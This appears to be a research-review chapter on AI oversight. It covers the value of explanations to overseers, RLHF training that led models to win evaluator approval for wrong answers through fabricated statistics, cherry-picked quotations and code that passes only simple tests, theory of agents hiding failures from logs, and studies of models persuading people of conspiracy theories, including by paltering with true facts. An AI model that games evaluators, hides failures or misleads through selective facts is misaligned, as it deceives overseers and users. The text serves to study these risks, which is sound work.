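Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to measure usefulness. They first define the decision: the possible actions, the possible facts, how likely each fact is, and a score for each combination of action and fact. For an overseer, the actions might be approving or rejecting a program, with a score of 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. They then calculate three quantities:

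Potential value = R(case) − R(prior)

Value added to the person's judgment = R(person's decision and explanation) − R(person's decision)

Behavioural value = B(with explanation) − B(without explanation)

R is the average score of a decision-maker who has only the information in brackets and uses it perfectly. B is the average score of real people in an experiment. The first quantity is the most anyone could gain by studying the individual case, the second is what the explanation could add to what the person already knows, and the third is what the explanation actually adds.

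Suppose half of all programs are good, an overseer working alone judges 70% of them correctly, and an explanation independently points to the right verdict 60% of the time. The explanation is better than chance, but it can't raise the best possible score above 70%, because whenever the two disagree, the overseer is more likely to be right. If the explanation were right 80% of the time, it could add ten percentage points. But if overseers who saw it got only 65% right, its behavioural value would be −5 points.

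Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from the case and the AI's prediction adds no information to them. A perfect reasoner with access to both would therefore never need it. Such explanations can help only because people miss things, for example when an overseer has no time to read all the code.

They applied the test to two earlier studies. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the potential value, so explanations had plenty of room to help. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8.

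Highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, which was not clearly worse than the gain from real highlights. Random highlights don't reflect the AI's reasoning or tell people anything about the review, but they may have led people to read more carefully, or to follow the AI more readily because it seemed to have reasons. The gain from the real highlights therefore doesn't show that people learned much from the highlighted words.

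In the second study, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. The explanations, including some written by experts, contained almost no information that people's own judgments lacked. Their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues argue that the test would have predicted this before anyone ran the experiment with explanations.

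An explanation can also contain information that the receiver fails to use. Guo and colleagues simulated an audit in which the language model Qwen3-14B judged whether another model had been trained on toxic comments. The three internal features that mattered most to the audited model contained nearly all the relevant information, but giving the auditor five features raised its accuracy by only 4 percentage points.

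The test requires a set of cases with known answers, but an overseer often wants help because nobody knows the answer yet. An average score can also look good despite rare disasters, unless the scoring gives them enough weight.

### The gain when the AI is right

A defender of explanations could reply that these experiments focus on wrong answers. People also reject good advice, and an explanation that persuades them to take it helps them. The highlighted hotel reviews support this, and conversations with a chatbot can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The BCG analysts quoted by Axios found that about 90% of participants did better when they used GPT-4 for brainstorming, and that they did best when they didn't edit its output.

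Participants in Spillner and colleagues' study also improved, from 65.5% correct on their own to 72.3% after seeing the AI's advice. But the 72.3% includes people who saw no explanation. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, so on average people would have done about as well by copying its answers.

An explanation that is equally convincing whether the AI is right or wrong has the same effect as telling people to trust the AI. This helps if the AI is usually right when it disagrees with the person. The table shows the net change in correct decisions over 100 disagreements, based on the switching rates for written explanations.

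| | AI right in 60 of 100 disagreements | AI right in 40 of 100 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI experience | +17 | −13 |
| People with AI experience | +16 | −2 |

The inexperienced people do slightly better with the better AI because they give in so easily, but they lose far more with the worse one. They can't tell which AI they have because they find both AIs' explanations about equally convincing.

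Gains and losses of this kind may partly cancel out across studies. Guo and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. They also point out that a simple summary of an AI's accuracy, the same for every case, can sometimes help people more than an explanation with more information about the case. For someone without AI experience in the table above, knowing how often the AI is right when it disagrees with people would be enough to decide whether to follow it.

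## A model trained on approval that argued for wrong answers

In the main experiment, researchers told a model which wrong verdicts to defend. A model can also learn to defend wrong answers without being told to, if people reward it for answers that look right.

Most chatbots are trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, or pick the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those ratings, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. The chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

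*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between the correct answer developers want, the answer a busy person approves, and the answer the reward model predicts that person will approve. People overlook subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model trained on their ratings has the same weaknesses.

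Suppose a model is right half the time, and evaluators approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its overall approval is 65%. If it learns to get 60% of answers right, approval rises to 70%. If its accuracy instead stays at 50% but it learns to argue so well that evaluators approve 65% of its wrong answers, approval rises to 77.5%, so training on approval favours the gain in persuasiveness over the gain in accuracy.

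### The same model before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, usually well over 3,000 words, and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it had to write a Python program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

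The researchers used two small open models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. They trained each one to imitate existing solutions, saved that version, and then trained it further with RLHF. For reading, they ran RLHF twice, with different reward models. The *task-specific* one learned from people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions, and the *general* one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers.

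The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program.

People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had written them. The 35 reading evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes per question. The 10 programming evaluators, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes per question and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

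| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. The *false positive rate*, which is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as right, also rose. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from the trained model failing on harder questions.

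With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing. Their approval also became weaker evidence that an answer was right. Suppose half of the answers are right, and evaluators approve 70% of the right ones both before and after training. With the false positive rates from that version of the experiment, an approved answer would be right 63% of the time before training and 52% of the time after.

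Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on reading questions from both versions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the version, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

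Wen and colleagues also tested rewarding the models for being correct rather than for seeming correct. The models were then correct more often, and the false positive rate rose much less. The reading model's arguments remained unconvincing, and evaluators often said they weren't sure.

### What the evaluators found convincing

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did it better. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with statistics that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. The evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

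The model also picked real quotations from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. One question asked whether the Belphins, characters in a science fiction story, were robots or aliens. Both the trained and untrained versions wrongly chose aliens and quoted the story. One evaluator noticed that the untrained version's quotation didn't support its answer, but another thought the trained version had provided the evidence needed. Cherry-picked quotations are harder to catch than invented ones because an evaluator who checks the passage will find them there.

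The trained model also contradicted itself less. Before training, one of its arguments began by defending answer A and ended by defending B, which revealed the mistake. Evaluators who rely on contradictions to spot errors lose that clue when a model becomes more consistent, even if it is no more accurate.

In the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find. The trained model's wrong programs were generally more tangled, so evaluators relied more on testing them than on reading them.

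The model had practised on simple tests in training, and evaluators usually wrote simple tests. Choosing these tests themselves therefore gave the evaluators less protection against a one-sided selection than it should have. An overseer's own questions are less useful if training has prepared the model for them.

### A judge who never saw the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later examined the code and argued that major bugs may explain much of the result. The human evaluators could read the passages, but both reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the passage.

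The model in training couldn't see much of the passage either, because the code cut each one to roughly its first tenth. Using GPT-4o as a judge, Chandna and colleagues estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original code, each trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time and wrote an argument for it. Because the model had so little chance to become more accurate, it could improve its score mainly by becoming more persuasive.

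They then fixed the training that used the general reward by giving the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training, switching to the newer Llama 3.1, and having the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They point out that they never told the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for deception. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source, and they say common training software often shortens texts. A commenter objected that the original paper had presented its setup as natural and that later papers had cited it that way.

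The reply makes a better case for hiding the passage from the reward model than for hiding it from the model in training. Many people rate answers without opening the source, and some oversight experiments deliberately hide the passage from the judge. But a developer who wanted correct answers would not normally hide the passage from the model that has to answer. The original paper called its methods standard and mentioned neither restriction. Its reading results show that training can produce persuasive wrong answers when neither the model nor its judge can check the facts, but the 24-point rise is not a good estimate of the effect of ordinary training.

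The critique has limits too. Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three versions and used no human evaluators. They also didn't test whether their model, which was right 72% of the time, could still have become more convincing in the other 28%. They attribute the original pattern, in which the training reward rose while accuracy fell, entirely to the missing text. But when they shortened the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the pattern did not return. The missing text clearly held accuracy back, but the new model or the new instructions must also have mattered.

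The criticism weakens the programming result less. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward was artificial in another way, since it was given for passing exactly two tests. Still, it predicted the evaluators' judgments almost as well as one evaluator's judgments predicted another's.

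These results come from small models from 2023 and 2024. Models in late 2026 are far more capable, which could mean fewer wrong answers, more convincing wrong answers, or both. Wen and colleagues also didn't vary the time limits or the evaluators' skill, and they asked evaluators only whether each answer was right or wrong. People with an hour and a better set of tests might have caught many of the errors.

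The critics don't dispute the general danger, and they note that it has already appeared in products trained on user feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that RLHF made AI assistants more indifferent to the truth and, in particular, more prone to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

### Looking good to someone who sees only part

The reward model in the reading task scored an argument without seeing the text it was about. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a mathematical theory of training with evaluators who see only part of what happened. Users of coding agents are often in this position, because the agent does most of its work out of sight and leaves a log or a final report.

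In the theory, the evaluator sees some evidence, forms a belief about what the agent probably did, and rates the agent by the expected value of that behaviour. Training therefore favours whatever has the highest *apparent* value. The evaluator can be wrong in either direction:

Overestimation = max(0, apparent value − true value)

Underestimation = max(0, true value − apparent value)

Lang and colleagues average the evaluator's overestimates and underestimates over everything the agent might do, and compare the agent with one whose behaviour is actually best. An agent shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better than the best agent and the evaluator overestimates it more. It shows *overjustification* if the evaluator underestimates it less but its true value is lower, which means it has given up some true value to look good. They prove that if the behaviour that looks best isn't actually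 the best, it must involve at least one of these failures, assuming that the same events always produce the same evidence.

In one example, an agent has two pieces of software to install. Installing the first always works and is worth 1 point. Trying the second adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails, and hiding a failure subtracts another point. If the second installation doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped after the first (a total of 1) or hid a failure (a total of −5).

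The table compares a fairly trusting evaluator, who thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure, with a suspicious one, who thinks the chance is 90%. The second installation works 50% of the time in the trusting evaluator's case and 10% of the time in the suspicious evaluator's.

| What the agent does | Trusting evaluator: true value | Trusting evaluator: apparent value | Suspicious evaluator: true value | Suspicious evaluator: apparent value |
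|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the first installation | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries the second and logs any failure | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries the second and hides any failure | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the trusting evaluator, the result is deceptive inflation. The agent should log its failures, but it learns to hide them because that looks better. With the suspicious evaluator, the result is overjustification. The agent should stop, since the second installation will probably fail. But stopping leaves nothing in the log, so the agent learns to try anyway and record the failure to prove that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

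Scepticism, which helped receivers in the numbers game, therefore has a drawback here. In this example, the agent gains from hiding its failures, and does so, unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. Above that level, the agent may waste effort on looking honest.

If the evaluator reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaves, the evaluator's estimates would be right on average and the problem would disappear. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. The evaluator would need to know the agent's selection rule, which overseers usually don't know.

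### Modelling what the evaluator believed

If evaluators can't see everything an AI does, developers could try to correct for what the evaluators missed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed the AI did, not of what it actually did.

They illustrate this with an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes it just moved in front of the ball, and evaluators watching on video thought it had grasped the ball and rated it well. Ordinary training would then reinforce hovering in front of the ball. A developer who knew what the evaluators thought they saw could instead conclude that they liked grasping, and reward that.

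The same method could correct for a flaw that evaluators sometimes miss. Suppose an evaluator gives a working program 2 points and a similar program −3 after spotting a security hole. The hole evidently lowered the score by 5 points. If the evaluator later gives 2 points to a program with a hole they missed, the developer can correct the score to −3.

The correction works only because the evaluator noticed a hole at least once. If they had missed every one, we couldn't tell from their ratings how much they dislike holes. Lang and Forré show that the ratings would fit an evaluator who *likes* security holes just as well. They call a model of the evaluator's beliefs *complete* when the ratings leave no such ambiguity. In practice, this requires evaluators to notice some, but not all, instances of every kind of flaw that can occur.

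Developers would also need to know what each evaluator believed. Lang and Forré relax this to a condition they call *covering*, which requires the developers' model to be flexible enough to represent the evaluator's beliefs and values, but not to match them exactly. In earlier simulations of their installation examples, Lang and colleagues found that even a perfect model of beliefs may not be enough. Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs led to the best behaviour in three of four cases, but not with the trusting evaluator above. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so developers can't learn from the ratings that the evaluator would object to switching them off.

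To make this practical, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a very capable AI model to describe what really happened. A second version of that model would stand in for the evaluator. Developers might tell it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable copy that might share the evaluator's blind spots. Lang and Forré call this part speculative and ran no experiments. A model told to imitate a person may change what it writes without changing how it represents the facts internally. The overseer would also still have to trust the capable model to recognise flaws that the overseer can't see.

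### Why the model needs no intention to mislead

These results don't require any intent to deceive. During training, some of the model's arguments happen to be more convincing than others. The reward model scores those higher, and training makes similar arguments more likely. Repeating this many times can produce a model that argues persuasively for wrong answers, although nobody planned it and the model may not distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

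According to the critique of the reading experiment, the model in training had not seen enough of the passage to know the right answer to most questions. On those questions it couldn't have been lying in the traditional sense, but its arguments still led evaluators to false conclusions. Lang and colleagues' definitions are based only on how good the behaviour is and how good it looks, not on intention.

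Wen and colleagues tried to detect the problem with a *probe*, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of trouble. An earlier version of the method had been almost perfect at recognising flawed code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs. On the model trained with RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing. There may have been no hidden intention to find, or the probe may not work on a different kind of model. Either way, an overseer can learn more than the probe reveals by having the model answer questions with known answers and counting how many of its wrong answers people approve.

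## Arguing for a false conclusion with true statements

The reading model that Wen and colleagues trained defended its wrong answers with invented statistics as well as real quotations, so their results can't show how far a model could mislead people using only true statements. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. In one of their four experiments, they told a model to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims.

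### Two sides of the same theory

The 3,996 participants, all American adults, each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as a plot behind the Kennedy assassination. They rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. Each person then discussed the theory with a language model. For a random half, the researchers told the model to argue that the theory was true, and for the other half, that it was false. In the first three experiments, a typical conversation took a little over five minutes. Participants wrote about 120 words and the model wrote 820 to 1,250. After the conversation, participants rated their confidence in the theory again.

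The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that researchers had retrained to almost never refuse a request. The second used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The third also used the standard version, but with the instruction that the model "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments".

| Experiment | Change in belief when the model argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
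|---|---|---|
| 1. GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| 2. Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3. Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at promoting a theory as at refuting it. People who started equally unsure ended up about 25 points apart, on average, because of a random assignment. Like Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, people who correctly allowed for a one-sided sender wouldn't have moved toward its side on average. The researchers had told participants that they would talk to an AI assistant and that some of the information might be inaccurate, but many seem to have treated the model as a helpful teacher anyway.

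A rise in belief didn't always move people away from the truth, though. The theories people named included a laboratory origin for COVID-19, which is much more plausible than a faked Moon landing. Costello and colleagues use conspiracy theories as a stand-in for claims with little credibility but accept that some are true. The experiments also had no group that chatted about a neutral topic, so part of each change may come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

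### What the truth instruction changed

Telling the model to be accurate cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6, for two reasons.

The model failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points on average. In the rest, the model argued for the theory but was less persuasive, with an effect of roughly 7.6 points, or 64% of its effect in the second experiment. Of the 7.3 points that the instruction removed, weaker arguments account for about four and the model's failure to argue its side for about three. The 7.6 is the better guide to how persuasive a mostly truthful argument can be, because the 4.6 includes conversations in which the model argued the opposite.

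Even the 7.6 points can't all be attributed to true statements. The researchers used software to extract the checkable claims, and an AI system with web access scored each from 0 (false) to 100 (true). They counted a claim as false if it scored below 40. With the truth instruction, 5.9% of the claims supporting the conspiracy theories were still false, compared with 26.5% in the first experiment. A typical conversation had 10 to 20 supporting claims, so it still contained about one false claim, which may account for much of the 7.6 points.

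Costello and colleagues therefore looked separately at the most accurate quarter of the conversations. In the third experiment, belief still rose by 5.1 points in these 94 conversations. This makes it less likely that false claims explain the whole rise, but the conversations weren't a random sample. The model may have been more accurate when discussing theories with some truth to them, in which case some of the rise in belief was justified.

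They conclude that the model was paltering. It could no longer make up evidence, but it could emphasize suggestive facts, leave out their context, or put true claims side by side so that they implied something false.

The comparison between the second and third experiments has some weaknesses. The researchers didn't register the third in advance, and its participants were on average about 11 years younger. But the model was about equally good at arguing against the theories in both experiments, which suggests that the two groups were about equally easy to persuade. It is also unclear how much of the drop came from demanding accuracy and how much from no longer allowing the model to invent evidence.

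The instruction did give the truth an advantage. When Costello and colleagues excluded conversations where the model refused to argue for the theory, arguing for it was still about 3 points less effective than arguing against it, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

### Four models, one of which wouldn't argue for the theories

In the fourth experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four newer models. They again gave the models permission to invent evidence, so any restraint had to come from the developers' training and safeguards.

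| Model told to argue for the theory | Change in belief | Conversations where it did so | Supporting claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21.4% | 3.6% |

Of the three models that mostly complied, Claude made the fewest false claims and had the largest effect, while Gemini made the most and had the smallest. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a model that made more false claims wasn't necessarily more persuasive.

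Despite its instructions, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory 62.5% of the time and openly refused another 15.6%. It did this by default, whereas GPT-4o had done so only occasionally when told to be accurate. Developers have since released newer models, so the table is better evidence that they can build such a model than of how current products behave.

People were also more reluctant to spread a theory than to believe it. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to publish it. The share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after a model argued against it, and rose by at most 8.8 points after a model argued for it. Nobody published anything, so this may partly reflect how people like to see themselves.

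### Corrections, and why people might not look for them

After a model had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that the model might have used false information. A second model, which could see the whole conversation and the first model's instructions, then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, belief fell by 14.6 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level.

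So people don't cling to beliefs they have just picked up from an AI. But the correction came immediately, from a model that knew exactly what the first one had done, and people rarely get that kind of help outside an experiment. The correction also worked by rebutting false claims. If the first model had made only true claims, the second would have had nothing to rebut and would have had to work out what was missing.

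People who were happy with the conversation may also have no reason to seek a correction. In the first experiment, those who heard the case for the theory rated the AI's arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 among those who heard the case against it. They also said they had learned more, and their trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37. The second experiment gave similar results. One likely reason is that people had picked theories they half believed, so arguments for the theory supported what they already partly believed.

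But in the same paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments, the AI that argued *against* the theories received higher ratings, by 0.23 standard deviations. Both results can be right only if the ratings reversed sharply in the later experiments. The paper's discussion repeats the original finding, so the pooled figure may have the wrong sign.

In the pooled data, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade.

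### Lies compared with selected facts

Conspiracy theories are hard to argue for using only true statements, because there may not be many facts that support them. News stories usually offer more facts to choose from. In *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) had language models write articles that were either positive or negative about their subject. Some articles used selected true statements from mainstream media accounts, others exaggerated, and others contained fabrications. The lies strongly affected people's feelings and opinions, but no more than the selected facts did.

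This differs from the conspiracy experiments, where GPT-4o was clearly more persuasive when it was free to lie. The difference may come from how many facts support each conclusion, though neither study tested this. Journalists report plenty of good and bad news about most subjects, so a writer can make either case using only true statements. Someone arguing that the Moon landing was fake has far fewer true statements to use.

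Fay, Ransom and colleagues (2025) compared true and false messages in *Truth over falsehood*. *Truth Wins*, the preprint of their work, reports that messages the writer meant to be true were more persuasive and that people were more likely to share them. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, argue instead that people wrongly believe the truth to be more persuasive. Even if Fay and colleagues are right, someone who palters could benefit from the same advantage, because a true message can support a false conclusion.

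### The number of claims

Models seem to persuade people mostly by giving them a lot of facts, or things that look like facts. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues. They gave the models eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. The most persuasive strategy, providing as much information as possible, shifted opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

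Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is a correlation across strategies that also differed in other ways, so it doesn't prove that the claims caused the increase. Two experiments that changed what the model could say give better evidence. In a study of voters published at the same time, persuasion fell substantially when the researchers told the model to use no factual claims, according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*.

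The other experiment limited how much the model could write. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) pitted AI against champion debaters, who had about eight paid hours to research the topics and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The AI still beat the debaters by 4.1 points after they trained against it, but only tied with them when the researchers limited it to replies of about 51 words at human speed. The limit changed speed and length together, so it isn't clear how much each mattered.

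More claims also meant more false ones. In the 2025 study, about 81% of all claims were accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the conspiracy experiments, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model searching for more and more facts will "run out of good ones".

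The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive. Telling one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to use fabricated information didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

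If so, a model barred from making false claims would keep much of its persuasive power. When GPT-4o focused on information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. That is more than 15 accurate claims per conversation, whereas under other strategies it made fewer than 10 claims, accurate or not.

### Full marks from the fact-checker

Rand has also warned that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission", in a university announcement republished by The Good Men Project. For example, someone could argue that the Moon landing was faked by pointing out that the sky in the astronauts' photographs has no stars and that NASA probably erased its original recordings of the first moonwalk. Both statements are true. But a camera set for a brightly lit surface won't pick up faint stars, and NASA was reusing old tapes, while other recordings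 of the broadcast survive. Once people know this, they can see that the two facts are about as likely if the landing was real as if it was fake, so they are hardly evidence of a hoax.

Selection can mislead even when every fact shown is real evidence. Suppose investigators have established 40 independent facts about an event. Ten of them are twice as likely if there was a plot, and the other 30 are twice as likely if there wasn't. Someone who starts out thinking a plot is 50% likely and sees all 40 facts should conclude that the chance of a plot is about one in a million. If a model instead shows that person only five of the ten facts that suggest a plot, and they don't consider how the facts were chosen, they will be 97% sure there was one.

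A fact-checker would rate all five statements true. Checking them more carefully wouldn't help, because the mistake comes from the 35 facts the model didn't show, and scoring each claim doesn't account for those. A useful check would have to start from the whole record.

Costello and colleagues call the accuracy of each claim *local* truth and the accuracy of the overall conclusion *global* truth. They think developers could train models for both, and GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests this is possible. But somebody has to decide which conclusions are true. That is easy for the Moon landing but much harder for a theory still under investigation, where a model that refused to argue for the theory might be suppressing something true. Many of the political issues in the 2025 study have no correct answer, because people who agree on the facts can still want different policies.

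### Is persuasion by evidence good news?

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford thinks results like these should cheer people up, because models persuade the same way everyone else does, by citing evidence and making arguments. This worked better than the psychological tricks the researchers tried. Stafford expects people to stop trusting models that turn out to be unreliable. Stafford also thinks people who hear one side will probably hear the other, especially during an election, and that in the long run the side with the facts behind it should have the advantage.

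There is good evidence for part of this. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that the same openness to evidence lets chatbots talk people out of conspiracy theories, including emerging ones. People who changed their minds after talking to DebunkBot, a chatbot built for this purpose, mostly credited its rational, evidence-based approach, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*. The truth also did better than the averages suggest in the first of Costello and colleagues' experiments. Arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for one moved 8% that far.

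But people who respond to evidence are only as well informed as the evidence they get allows. The participants in those experiments were open to argument, and their views moved in whichever direction the researchers had picked at random.

Stafford's point about trust applies better to lies than to palters. People who catch a model inventing a document will trust it less next time. But if they look up a fact the model selected, they will find that it is true and may trust the model more.

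Hearing the other side would help, since an opponent has an incentive to bring up the facts that the first speaker left out. Voters usually hear from opponents during an election campaign, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to refinance a mortgage probably won't hear from anybody else.

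## AI summaries of search results, reviews and news

Someone who looks up raw milk on a search engine gets links to pages for and against it, whereas a one-sided conversation with a chatbot may never show them the other side. But search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the links, and a reader in a hurry may read only that. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested how a one-sided summary affects people who are also shown both sides.

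### A one-sided summary on a balanced page

The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 2,004 American adults. Each person looked at a mock page of search results on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified foods. Every page on a topic had the same twelve results in random order. Four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral.

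About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The rest also saw a summary of about 100 words, either at the top of the page or in the middle. The researchers had told GPT-4o to highlight only the benefits or only the harms in the summary. GPT-4o worked only from the twelve results, so the summary added no facts to the page.

Participants then answered questions on six-point scales. The table shows how far the summaries moved their answers, compared with people who saw no summary.

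| | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude (for example, whether drinking raw milk is good or bad) | +0.38 | −0.40 |
| Intention to do it | +0.15 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| Policy support | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.34 |

The two groups' attitudes differed by almost 0.8 points, or about half a standard deviation. Harm summaries also changed intentions and policy views, while benefit summaries had no clear effect on either. However, the difference in strength between the two kinds of summary was not statistically significant on any of the three measures, so the results don't prove that harm summaries are more persuasive.

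Xu and colleagues describe the policy question as measuring support for restrictions, such as limits on selling raw milk, so a summary of the harms should have raised the score, but the score fell. They report that opinions moved in the summary's direction, so they had probably reversed the scale.

Someone who had read all twelve results should have learned nothing new from the summary. People's views still shifted after seeing it, so they either skipped some of the results or counted the same points twice. They spent at least as long on the page as people who had no summary, so they didn't just read the summary and leave.

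The summary's position mattered less than its presence. A harm summary at the top lowered attitudes by 0.26 points more than one in the middle. The corresponding 0.15-point difference for benefit summaries could have been due to chance, and position had no clear effect on intentions or policy views.

Benefit summaries had more effect on people who knew little about the topic, while familiarity made little difference to the effect of harm summaries. People who trusted AI more were generally more easily influenced. Benefit summaries clearly raised intentions only among people who rated their trust in AI above about 4.4 out of 6. But participants rated their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, which may have influenced their ratings. About one in five also gave the wrong answer when asked whether the page had contained an AI summary. People who hadn't noticed the summary could hardly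 have taken into account how an AI had chosen its contents.

The experiment can't show how often real search summaries are this slanted, because the researchers had these summaries slanted on purpose. Some of the pages also contained false health claims, so the shifts didn't come only from selecting true statements. The researchers told participants about the false claims afterwards.

### Before or after the reviews

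Position had a much larger effect in an online shopping experiment from September 2026. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 Americans to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and rubbish bags for a friend. For each product, participants read the Amazon description and rated the product on a five-point scale. They then saw either an AI summary or four customer reviews and rated the product again. Finally, they saw the other and rated the product a third time.

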